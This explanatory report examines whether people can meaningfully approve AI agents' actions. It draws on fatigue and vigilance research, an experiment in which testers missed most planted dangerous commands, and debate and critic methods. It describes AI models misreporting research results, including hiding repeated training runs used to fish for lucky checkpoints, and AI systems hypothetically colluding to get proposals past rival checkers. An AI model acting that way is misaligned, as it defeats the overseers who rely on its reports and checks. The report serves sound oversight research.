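But the result depends on who pays for the damage. If the company in the example had to pay the full $1,000, review would pay for itself. Catalini and colleagues therefore recommend liability rules that make companies pay for more of the harm they cause. Not every company takes the cheapest course, however. Anthropic could have sent maintainers all 37,966 candidates, but it left most of them waiting. The model shows how the incentive to skip review arises, but it does not include an estimate of how many companies act on it.

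### More approvers, slower agents and bigger bundles

One response is to hire more approvers, and in some places capacity has grown quickly. Anthropic reports that one release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Both companies could assign their own staff to work on their own products, whereas an open-source project often depends on a few volunteers.

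Hiring also has to continue for as long as the number of agents grows. If the company in the example went from 500 agents to 1,000, it would need 334 approvers. New approvers may review more slowly or catch fewer problems, which Catalini and colleagues account for by multiplying hours of checking by experience. Hiring therefore works best when reviewing is easy to teach.

The company could also slow the agents down. Ten careful approvers can handle proposals from at most 30 agents, or 24 at a load of 0.8. Software can enforce such a limit by refusing new proposals once the queue reaches a certain length, while the agents continue work that needs no approval. Anthropic does something similar by considering how many reports maintainers already have before contacting them, according to its *About this dashboard*. Slowing the agents down preserves the approval gate, but the company gives up much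 of the work it bought them to do, and a competitor may not slow its own agents.

Bundling saves time only on whatever the proposals have in common. Suppose an approver spends three of the five minutes understanding the task and two on the particular action. Twenty related proposals then take 43 minutes to review together, compared with 100 separately. The company would need 72 approvers instead of 167, and no bundle, however large, would bring the number below 67. The number can go lower only if approvers stop looking at every item. They might check the rule that produced the bundle, which is enough if the rule alone determines what happens. Or they might check a sample, but if one proposal in a bundle of 50 is harmful, a random sample of five will miss it nine times out of ten.

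Sending people fewer proposals helps more than any of these, whether through better triggers, rules made in advance or an AI model that reviews routine cases. Sandboxing cut approval requests in Claude Code by 84 percent. If it worked equally well here, 320 proposals an hour would remain, which is still a load of 2.7 for ten approvers. Bundling would reduce the load to about 1.15, and also slowing the agents by 30 percent would reduce it to 0.8. Each approver would then judge about 22 proposals an hour, all day, nearly all of them harmless.

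## Why people approve what they should refuse

An approver who has enough time for every proposal can still let harmful ones through. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that measured how often this happens with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

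The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6 percent of the time. Auto mode, a setting in which an AI model decides whether each action may run, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only six that auto mode allowed. The other two figures in the table are calculated from these.

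| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers refused about 15 percent of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5 percent of those it allowed, so the commands that got past auto mode were probably harder for people to judge too.

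The share of dangerous commands that testers caught also fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

These figures may not carry over to ordinary work. The testers had no code of their own at risk, and a developer who could lose a week's work might read more carefully. But the testers also knew that someone was watching, which may have made them more careful than usual. Each tester saw only one planted command, so a company choosing approvers can't tell from the overall rate whether a thousand people would each catch about one dangerous command in seven, or whether a small group would catch nearly all of them and the rest almost none.

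The decline over the session is less certain than the overall rate, because Anthropic does not say whether it chose at random when to show the planted command. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been the ones who click fastest.

Anthropic was also assessing its own product, and it published the result in the announcement that auto mode would become the default for most individual and team subscribers. The announcement omits the number of harmless commands that auto mode blocked in the same sessions. Anthropic compared auto mode with people working through a stream of requests, not with careful reviewers. Its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) warned that the feature was no substitute for careful human review where the stakes are high, and the August announcement still recommends such review for major changes to live systems.

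None of these limits seems large enough to explain a gap of 75 percentage points. People who answer many permission requests in a row probably miss most of the dangerous ones, even when the danger is obvious, though the exact share on real projects is unknown.

### Habituation

Psychologists have described several effects that could lead people to approve what they should refuse, and a remedy for one may not work for another. One of these effects is habituation, which comes from repetition. The retailer's employee, for example, clicked yes to the sixtieth request of the afternoon without reading it.

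Usage data from Claude Code fit this pattern. Anthropic reports that users approve 97 percent of permission requests. About 62 percent of users have at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for operating system commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. If the testers in the experiment refused ordinary requests about 3 percent of the time, as users do, then refusing at random at that rate would have caught about 3 percent of the dangerous commands. They caught 13.6 percent, so at least some of them were reading the requests.

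### The decline of vigilance

Vigilance declines with time on a task, even when the task isn't repetitive in the way permission requests are. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* reports that the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why British airmen were missing German submarines on radar. In his best-known laboratory task, people watched a clock-like pointer for the occasional double step. Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in *The vigilance decrement*, their review of the research since then, that performance in Mackworth's studies had clearly declined after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect.

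*Neural signatures of vigilance decrements predict behavioural errors before they occur* reports a recent experiment on this decline, in which participants worked through 110-second blocks. When each block contained 16 targets, people missed 29 percent in the first block and later settled at about 17 percent. When each block contained only two, misses rose from 40 percent to 76 percent by the end. With so few targets, the figure for any single block is unreliable, but the miss rates in the two conditions moved steadily in opposite directions.

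Researchers have argued since the 1960s about what exactly declines. Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to tell targets from everything else, called sensitivity or d′, from the criterion, which is how much evidence the person wants before reporting a target. In the standard version,

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the person flags. The approver in the report's first table caught 80 percent of harmful proposals and refused about 5 percent of harmless ones, which gives a d′ of about 2.5. Suppose colleagues complain about needless refusals, and the approver becomes reluctant enough that false alarms fall to 1 percent. With the same d′, the catch rate drops to about 56 percent. The approver is as skilled as before but now needs to be surer before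 saying no.

Some of the early studies that Klein and Feltmate review found a loss of sensitivity, while others found only a stricter criterion. Klein and Feltmate add that people may also stop looking for a while, which reduces both catches and false alarms. A break may help an approver who has stopped looking, but not one who has learned that refusals cause trouble.

### Rare targets

The signals in vigilance experiments are brief, so a person who looks away for a moment misses them, but a permission request at an approval gate stays on the screen until somebody answers it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that X-ray images also remain in view until the radiologist moves on. People still miss rare targets in such images.

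People miss more targets in a visual search when targets are rare. In a 2005 study by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people missed 7 percent of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent of the images did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a larger difference in a game where players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Players may have missed some of the rarest items because they had hardly ever seen them before.

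This complicates the formula for misses given earlier, because reviewers catch a smaller share of harmful proposals when such proposals are rarer. With Wolfe and colleagues' figures, 1,000 proposals would produce 35 misses at a base rate of 50 percent and 3 at a base rate of 1 percent. Misses would fall only about twelvefold, although harmful proposals became 50 times rarer. Making an agent safer still reduces the harm that gets through, but less than proportionally.

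One cause may be a change of criterion, meaning that people need more evidence to report a target when targets are rare. In a 1960s experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, people looked for a slightly larger disk in a row of six. When larger disks were rarer, people reported them less often, whether or not one was there. Another cause may be wandering attention. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 percent of trials, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering.

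The effect is hard to remove. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven remedies, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. Only one, inserting bursts of trials with frequent targets and feedback, improved the detection of rare targets, and it also increased false alarms. The participants were searching pictures, which is a different skill from reading commands, but the results are a reason not to assume that a compulsory delay or a second approver will solve the problem.

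### Automation bias

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence speaks against it, can affect an approver who is fresh, has seen no earlier requests and expects some requests to be harmful. An agent's proposal is itself a suggestion to approve. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) also points to anchoring, which makes people more likely to agree with a system if they see its answer before forming their own.

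An agent can strongly influence even specialists. For *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026) asked 50 experts in causal inference to analyze data with an AI agent and recommend whether to continue a program. The data concerned a fictional farming cooperative, and the experts had to decide, for example, whether to measure success by crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*). For each decision, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favor, and the agent made the best honest case for that option. The experts didn't know about the coin flip.

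On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time. The rate would have been 50 percent if the agent had had no influence. More than half later rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments and only 15 percent mentioned the agent.

This deference was not necessarily an error. An analyst with no strong view loses little by following a reasonable suggestion, so the 86 percent can't be read as a miss rate. The trial's closest measure of error was how often people recommended a policy that conflicted with their own estimate. The agent's preference seemed to make such conflicts more common, but the result was too uncertain to rule out chance.

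### Telling the effects apart

A company that wants to know which effect is weakening its gate can change one condition at a time and see whether the catch rate improves.

| Effect | What brings it on | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Many similar, harmless requests | Make requests look different from one another |
| Decline of vigilance | A long time on the task | Give the approver a break |
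| Missing rare targets | Very few harmful proposals | Add known harmful ones |
| Automation bias | A suggestion from the machine | Ask for the approver's own view first |

Anthropic's experiment with the 1,053 testers did not separate the effects in this way. Fifty requests bring both repetition and lost time, every tester saw only one dangerous command, and each request came from the agent. But testers missed about five in six dangerous commands near the start of a session, before repetition or tiredness could build up much. Rarity and trust in the agent are more likely explanations for those misses, and some testers may not have understood the command.

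### When asking less catches more

If answering requests uses up attention, a gate that asks about harmless actions leaves less for the harmful ones. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a model of this trade-off. Software gives each action a risk score, lets the low-scoring ones run and sends the rest to a reviewer, whose reliability falls as requests accumulate:

r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − s × max(0, ℓ − C))

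Here r(ℓ) is the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action at request number ℓ. C is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before tiring, s is how much the chance falls with each further request, and r_min is the lowest it can go. Turan sets s at 0.02 and r_min at 0.2. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 therefore catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests, but has a 50 percent chance of catching one at request 50 and a 20 percent chance from request 65 onward.

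Turan applied the model to 125 agent actions, deliberately weighted toward difficult cases. With a capacity of 25, the best policy was to send about 64 percent of the actions to the reviewer, which let 42 percent of the dangerous ones through. Some of these ran because the software never sent them for review, and others because the reviewer was tired and approved them. Sending every action for review let 57 percent of the dangerous ones through.

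This result comes from a simulation with no human reviewers. Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve and acknowledges that the result follows directly from that assumption. Even a tired reviewer in the model has a 20 percent chance of stopping a dangerous action, so skipping reviews at random would let more dangerous actions through. Asking for approval less often helps only if the software's risk score can pick out actions that are mostly harmless, because the dangerous ones then reach reviewers earlier, before they are as tired.

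Turan classed 83 of the 125 actions as dangerous, whereas nearly all requests in ordinary use are harmless. A good filter could therefore remove many more requests, and the gain might be larger than in the simulation. But the simulation also assumes that the reviewer starts out perfect, which Turan calls optimistic. Anthropic's testers caught about 17 percent of dangerous commands at first, and that rate fell by 12 points over a long session. Keeping them alert would have prevented that drop at most, so the gate would still have missed most of the dangerous commands.

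### Whether approving erodes the skill it needs

Approvers may also lose skills over months or years, and rest does not fix this as it fixes tiredness. In her 1983 paper *Ironies of automation*, Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more an automated system can do, the more its operators lose their skills and their awareness of what is going on, so they are least prepared when they most need to step in. Mitchell and colleagues apply this argument to AI agents and sum up their position as "oversight degrades the overseer."

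They first argue that people who approve an agent's work get less practice at gathering evidence, weighing alternatives and noticing faults, and that newcomers may never learn these skills. At the retailer, a database administrator who no longer writes deletion commands may eventually fail to notice when one uses the wrong date.

People sometimes approve faulty work because they rely on shortcuts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the agent's code was correct. This saves time, but it lets faulty code through whenever the tests don't cover the fault.

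Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, a tired user's approval counts as a success. The agent may then learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make careless approval even more likely.

The predicted feedback loop, in which approvers get worse at catching harmful proposals over time, is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Much of it concerns people who use AI for their own work, including a study of brain activity during essay writing, or consists of developers' reports that supervising agents is dull. This evidence does not show that the same approvers catch fewer harmful proposals after a year than they did at the start.

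Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. These points suggest that adapting will be harder, but they don't show that people can't do it. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that better explanations and records will solve the problem, but they note that explanations can be wrong and that no interface can make up for sessions that are too long.

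Proposed remedies include regular work without AI, rotation between tasks and having approvers record their own view before they see the agent's. These all take time, so a company that adopts them gives up part of what it hoped to save by using agents.

### Interruptions and rejected plans

Data on Claude Code use suggest that experience doesn't simply make people passive. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any step-by-step approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops.

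Users interrupt agents more often as they gain experience, which Anthropic interprets as a change of strategy. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. If using agents only made people inattentive, we would expect experienced users to interrupt less often.

The rise in interruptions has other possible explanations. An agent that runs without stopping for approval gives its user more to interrupt. People who reach 750 sessions have chosen to keep using the product, and they may have been more attentive from the start. Many interruptions also have little to do with safety. In Anthropic's sample, 32 percent supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17 percent came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 percent came because the user had enough help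 to continue alone.

People also interrupt an agent only after it has started acting. That is usually soon enough to fix a badly written function, but it was too late to save many of Summer Yue's emails.

Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, but only 3 percent of requests for a single permission. So these users do refuse when the request concerns something they care about. A plan comes before the work starts and describes it in terms of the user's goal, whereas a permission request interrupts the work and concerns one technical step.

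Still, a user may reject a plan because it chooses the wrong design or leaves out a feature, so the 39 percent refusal rate doesn't measure how often people notice danger. To find out whether people also catch more harm in plans, Anthropic would have to hide a dangerous step in some of them and count the refusals, as it did with single commands.

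## Proposals that the approver is not able to judge

Suppose a finance ministry asks an AI system how to raise incomes along a poor stretch of coast. The system proposes a ten-year plan to close twelve small ports and build one large one, paid for with bonds. An experienced economist has a week to decide whether to approve it and no other requests to answer. The economist could read every page carefully and still not know whether the plan would leave the coast richer or poorer.

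Breaks and shorter queues don't help with this. In signal detection terms, the economist's d′ (the ability to tell good plans from bad) is close to zero for such plans, so the economist can stop more bad plans only by refusing about as large a share of the good ones. To test whether time is the limit, the ministry could give some approvers an hour and others a week to judge a mix of plans already known to be good or bad. If the extra time makes no difference, the approvers lack the ability to judge the plans.

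### The argument from competence

The argument that approval is worth little in such cases runs as follows:

1. The system knows things that bear on the proposal and that the approver does not know.
2. The approver must therefore rely on the system's own account of the proposal.
3. The approver cannot tell an accurate account from a convincing but wrong one.
4. A yes therefore adds little beyond the trust the approver already had in the system.

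People often leave out step 3, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. Probability theory shows why:

odds that the plan is good, after reading = odds before reading × (chance of so convincing an account if the plan is good / chance if it is bad)

If nine in ten of the system's plans are good, the economist starts with odds of 9 to 1 that a given plan is good. If bad plans come with an equally convincing account as often as good ones do, spending a week reading the account doesn't change those odds. If bad plans came with one only a quarter as often, the odds would rise to 36 to 1, or about a 97 percent chance that the plan is good.

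Step 1 is already true of some ordinary work. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on workplace tasks, people with an AI assistant met 58.7 percent of the checks on their work, while the best model working alone met 93.7 percent. These figures measure how well people do the tasks, but people may be better at judging the work than at doing it.

Step 2 is easier to dispute. An approver who can't follow how a system reached a result may be able to test the result, ask another expert or check how the system's earlier proposals turned out. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that legislatures can delegate decisions to central banks because they can monitor the bank, assess its performance and take the power back. Rost argues that a superintelligent authority would undermine these safeguards, since people might be unable even to assess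 its record. Most approvers face a much smaller gap between themselves and the system, but a record is still little help in judging ten-year plans if the oldest plan is two years old.

Even if the whole argument holds, the approver can refuse a plan for reasons that don't depend on the system's knowledge. The economist may not know whether the large port will pay for itself, but can decide that the ministry should not close a town's only port, whatever the benefit.

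### A proof, a cipher and a port

How much an approver has to take on trust depends on the kind of proposal. Suppose an AI system submits a proof that a train's control software can never release the brakes while a door is open. A proof checker, a program that tests each step against fixed rules of logic, can confirm the proof even if it runs to thousands of pages and no engineer can follow it. The engineer only has to read the statement being proved and the assumptions behind it. The train could still be unsafe, because the statement might cover the software but not a broken door sensor. For some software, stating exactly what it should do takes as much work as writing it.

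The approver needs even less understanding to check an attack on a cipher. The approver encrypts a message with a secret key, gives the system only the encrypted text, and checks whether the system can recover the message. The chance of guessing a 128-bit key is negligible, so one success is nearly conclusive if the system had no other way to find the key or the message. If the full attack would take too much computing power to run, the system could demonstrate it only on a weakened cipher, and the approver would have to trust the argument that it works on the real one.

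The port plan allows neither kind of test. The economist can check the arithmetic, the sources and the legal position, but the large port may not open until year eight. In Catalini and colleagues' model, long feedback delays like this one make verification expensive. Even in year ten, nobody will know how the coast would have done if it had kept its small ports.

These differences also affect what AI systems are good at. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* notes that many evaluations over the past year found agents making progress on tasks where success is easy to verify. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Joe Carlsmith similarly argues that some types of AI safety research are much easier for people to evaluate than others. An approver who has judged proofs and programs well therefore has little reason to expect to judge long-term plans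 as well.

### Whether checking is easier than finding

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), doubts that people can check an AI's plans for "pivotal" acts, meaning acts large enough to protect the world from other dangerous AI systems. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that if people can't already perform such an act, any plan for it must depend on something the artificial general intelligence (AGI) has worked out and they have not. They therefore can't use their own knowledge to trace the plan's results. He concludes that there is "no pivotal output of an AGI that is humanly checkable" and would make the world safe once checked.

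Yudkowsky illustrates this with an air conditioner. Someone in the thirteenth century could study the complete design and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the design depends on physical laws that nobody knew yet.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied the same year in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He called the claim that people couldn't verify such proposals "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", and said that in practical research and development, checking is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". For example, a buyer who couldn't design a graphics chip can run programs on one to see how fast it is, and many people who couldn't have invented a physical theory can check its predictions.

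A thirteenth-century owner of an air conditioner could switch it on and feel the cold air, and some decisions need no more checking than that. But the owner would not know to ask whether the gas inside was poisonous. Checking is hardest when the main difficulty is knowing what to ask, which often takes expertise.

Experts can also miss a subtle mistake. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colors are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before one found the flaw. Kempe's mistake was honest, but someone trying to deceive readers could have put the flaw where they were least likely to look. Experience with honest work may therefore make checking a dishonest system's work seem easier than it is.

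Even if checking a plan is much easier than finding one, checking may still take too long for an approval gate to work. If experts would need 10,000 years to find a plan and a hundredth of that time to check it, the check would take a century.

Christiano accepts part of this. The problems he thinks are real obstacles to making AI safe include tampering that people couldn't recognize however long they examined a proposed action, and bad actions with no visible consequences for many years. The port plan could easily be of the second kind.

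In a later reply, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, John Wentworth guesses that most of his disagreement with Christiano about AI is explained by whether solutions to problems are generally easy to verify. He thinks Christiano assumes they are, and that his own other views would mostly come to match Christiano's if he made the same assumption.

Yudkowsky asks whether people can foresee all of a plan's effects, which is a very high standard. No approver can do that even for a colleague's plan, and most gates only have to stop proposals that are clearly worse than doing nothing. Christiano's comparison is the better guide for everyday proposals. It is much less reassuring for proposals that nobody can test and whose faults appear late. Researchers have proposed the aids described next for these cases.

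### Splitting a proposal into parts

One way to help the approver is to divide the proposal until each part is small enough for someone to judge. The ministry would split the port plan into questions such as how much cargo the new port will attract, what construction will cost and how the bonds will be repaid. If the cargo forecast were still too difficult, the ministry could split it again by type of goods or by year. People, or AI systems they trust with small questions, would answer each question, and the economist would combine the answers.

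The idea comes largely from research on training. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes an early version, iterated amplification, in which developers train a model on a hard question by combining answers to easier ones. *What Success Might Look Like*, an essay that imagines how people might direct a superintelligent system, offers a looser version in which people who can't evaluate something reshape the problem with the system's help until they can engage with it. They need to understand only the parts that directly affect them.

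Splitting a proposal among specialists works poorly when the fault is in how the parts fit together. One specialist may find it reasonable for bond repayments to start in year six, and another may find it realistic for the port to open in year eight. Only someone who compares the two answers will notice that repayments start two years before the port has any income. If the system that wrote the plan also chooses how to split it, such faults can stay hidden even if the plan contains no false statements.

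False alarms also add up. If a plan has 40 parts and the checkers wrongly object to 2 percent of sound parts, they will object to at least one part in 55 percent of sound plans (1 − 0.98⁴⁰). The economist has to resolve those objections, which may require the understanding that splitting the plan was meant to make unnecessary.

### AI critics

The ministry could also ask another AI model to list the plan's faults. The economist would then check each objection, which is easier than searching the whole plan, just as confirming an underlined spelling mistake is easier than finding one.

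AI critics have improved quickly at finding known kinds of error. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tested them on papers that evaluate public policies, which is close to what the economist has to judge. The first "reasoning" models found around 30 percent of the errors. By February 2026, about eighteen months later, the best models found five in six, and in July one model found 99 percent. The 99 percent figure is for papers with a single error, and all the errors in the test were of types the researchers had defined in advance. The test therefore doesn't measure how often a critic would notice a new kind of mistake, or a choice that becomes a mistake only because of something that happens in year seven.

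A critic can also object to things that are fine. In *Counsel* (2026), people reviewed AI critiques of agents' work on data analysis and customer service, and rated between 43 and 63 percent of them "spot on", depending on the critic and the task. Some of the others pointed to the right place but gave poor reasons. The critics were Qwen3 and GPT-OSS-120B, which are well behind the best current models, and they did better with more reasoning effort. Still, an economist who receives twenty objections and can't tell which half are sound is no closer to judging the proposal.

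A shared list of faults may also make reviewers think alike. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a trial in which four people rated a conference paper using the same AI critique. They gave the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the conference's own reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. With one paper and four people, the difference could be chance, but it is another reason to have reviewers record their own views before seeing the critique.

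### Debate between AI systems

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides which of them is right. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018, on the theory that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. In the port case, one system would defend the plan and the other attack it. The systems take turns answering each other's claims, so the economist only has to follow the points on which they still disagree.

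In earlier experiments, debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, but without that advantage it didn't consistently beat asking the judge without a debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as "mirror life". The human experiments had 507 participants. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words.

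Debate raised the share of correct answers from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. In a comparison group, participants questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the true statement in half the sessions and the false one in the rest. Their accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change small enough to be due to chance.

Most approval gates resemble the single adviser, with one agent making the case for its own proposal. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports that in earlier experiments with human advisers, many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence. An agent at a real gate is not instructed to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Approvers will therefore usually do better than these participants did, but because the agent is usually right, not because they can tell when it is wrong.

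The gain from debate is also less impressive than it looks. The participants' accuracy started below 50 percent because the researchers made sure that about half of them held a mistaken belief about the topic. A debate that only confused everyone into guessing would have raised it to 50 percent. After the debate, participants were still wrong 42 percent of the time, which is far too often for an approval gate on anything important. Groups reached 65.3 percent accuracy when Carro and colleagues combined their members' answers by weighted voting.

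Debate had mixed results when weaker AI models were the judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0 percent, although the fall could be due to chance. A ministry therefore can't assume that debate will help a weaker model as it helps people.

Debate may also help less as the debaters grow more capable. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study that compared debate with three other contests between an overseer and a stronger AI system. Debate succeeded most often for a given gap in ability, but all four succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

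Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, changed the rules so that the advisers cooperate. Two AI advisers who start with different answers look for the crux, the particular premise or step that divides them, and either may switch to the other's answer. On very difficult exam questions, weaker AI judges chose correctly 62.1 percent of the time with this method and 49.2 percent with ordinary debate. Roughly,

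judge's accuracy = chance that both advisers settle on the right answer + chance that they still disagree × chance that the judge then picks correctly

The formula leaves out cases where both advisers agree on the wrong answer, because the judge nearly always accepts what they agree on. When agreement is common, accuracy depends mostly on the advisers and hardly at all on the judge. That is good if the advisers are honest, as Jiang and colleagues assume. But it also leads back to the conclusion of the competence argument, because the judge's approval then adds little beyond trust in the advisers.

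### Rival proposals and shared blind spots

The ministry could instead ask several AI systems for a plan, without showing any of them the others' work. If two recommend one large port and a third recommends repairing the small ones, the economist can look for the assumption behind the difference, perhaps a forecast of fuel prices. Each system can then criticize the other plans. The economist can find out where the plans conflict without fully understanding every one.

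Agreement between systems is harder to interpret because they may miss the same faults. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) studies a rule under which a committee of models accepts an AI-written database query only if every member agrees. If each of three models misses 20 percent of harmful proposals, and their misses are independent, all three will miss only 0.8 percent (0.2³). But if a tenth of harmful proposals contain a fault that no model can detect, all three will miss about 10 percent, even though each still misses 20 percent overall, and adding more models hardly changes that.

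*CoworkerBench* provides some evidence of such blind spots. The share of failures that each AI judge caught was 24 to 33 percentage points lower for its own model than for other models, after adjusting for how other judges did on the same work. *Counsel* found no significant bias among judges toward their own models, but it tested different, less capable models and measured how often they objected, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

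It is therefore safer to use a critic based on a different model from the one that wrote the proposal. Diversity also helped in Carro and colleagues' experiments. In panels of identical AI judges, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it. In mixed panels, the pattern was reversed. But models from different companies learn from much of the same text, and may share mistakes that comparing them would not reveal. If every economic model in that text overestimates port traffic, all three plans may overestimate it too.

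Yudkowsky objects more radically that sufficiently intelligent systems could cooperate with each other against the people who set them up as rivals. For example, the system that wrote a design could promise the system checking it a share of the gains for letting it through. He adds that systems of human-level intelligence could not make this kind of deal, so the objection does not apply to today's AI critics. Christiano replies that developers don't have to rely on the systems' incentives, because they can use training to keep searching for an AI "which raises compelling objections to other AI systems' proposals". This makes collusion less likely, but someone still has to decide which objections are compelling.

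### Persuasion

That decision is difficult because AI systems have become very good at seeming convincing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In one, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. Fifty-six elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinions by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising real donations.

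The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much they say. They replied almost instantly, averaging 294 words per reply and about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the systems to replies of about 50 words at human speed, the systems made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

Participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones, which is the most important finding for an approver. The share of false claims barely correlated (0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up. False claims were also as closely linked as true ones to the feeling of having learned a lot. An economist who feels well informed by the system's account should therefore not treat that feeling as evidence that the account is right.

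The experiments differ from an approval gate in that the AI systems had instructions to persuade, the participants were online volunteers discussing politics, and nobody had asked them to look for errors. An expert approver may be harder to persuade. AI's lead over the human persuaders was slightly smaller among participants who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 among those who knew less. The effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, but an approver may have to decide within a week.

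As a precaution, the ministry can limit the length of the system's case and have somebody check the claims in it, since 12 claims are easier to check than 37. A short case leaves more out, so the economist also needs access to the full plan and the data behind it. The next section covers what an explanation should contain.

### Research reports that overstate their results

A system can also mislead an approver without being told to persuade anyone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new way of training AI models. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips. The researchers compared each model's method with a recent one that people had developed and the models had never seen. Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's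 gain, and Fable 5's achieved no real improvement.

The models' reports made their work look better than it was. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance. If a method has no effect and its score varies randomly from run to run, the best of ten runs will on average score about 1.5 standard deviations above the true value. In its working record, Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Both reports also described their methods as newer than they were.

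Owen and Bye say it is unclear how much of this was deliberate cheating, real confusion or incoherent behavior. The cause makes little difference to an approver. The claims about novelty left out what mattered without being strictly false, so a reader who checked each sentence could still have come to the wrong conclusion.

These findings also bear on an argument between Yudkowsky and Christiano. Christiano expected AI systems to surpass people at research and at persuasion at about the same time, and leaned very slightly toward research coming first. If persuasion comes first, debates and critics become less trustworthy before AI can do the research that would improve them. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments and Epoch AI's test suggest that persuasion came first, but the experiments cover only text conversations and the test covers a single problem in AI training. In fields where computers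 can check the results, research may well have come first.

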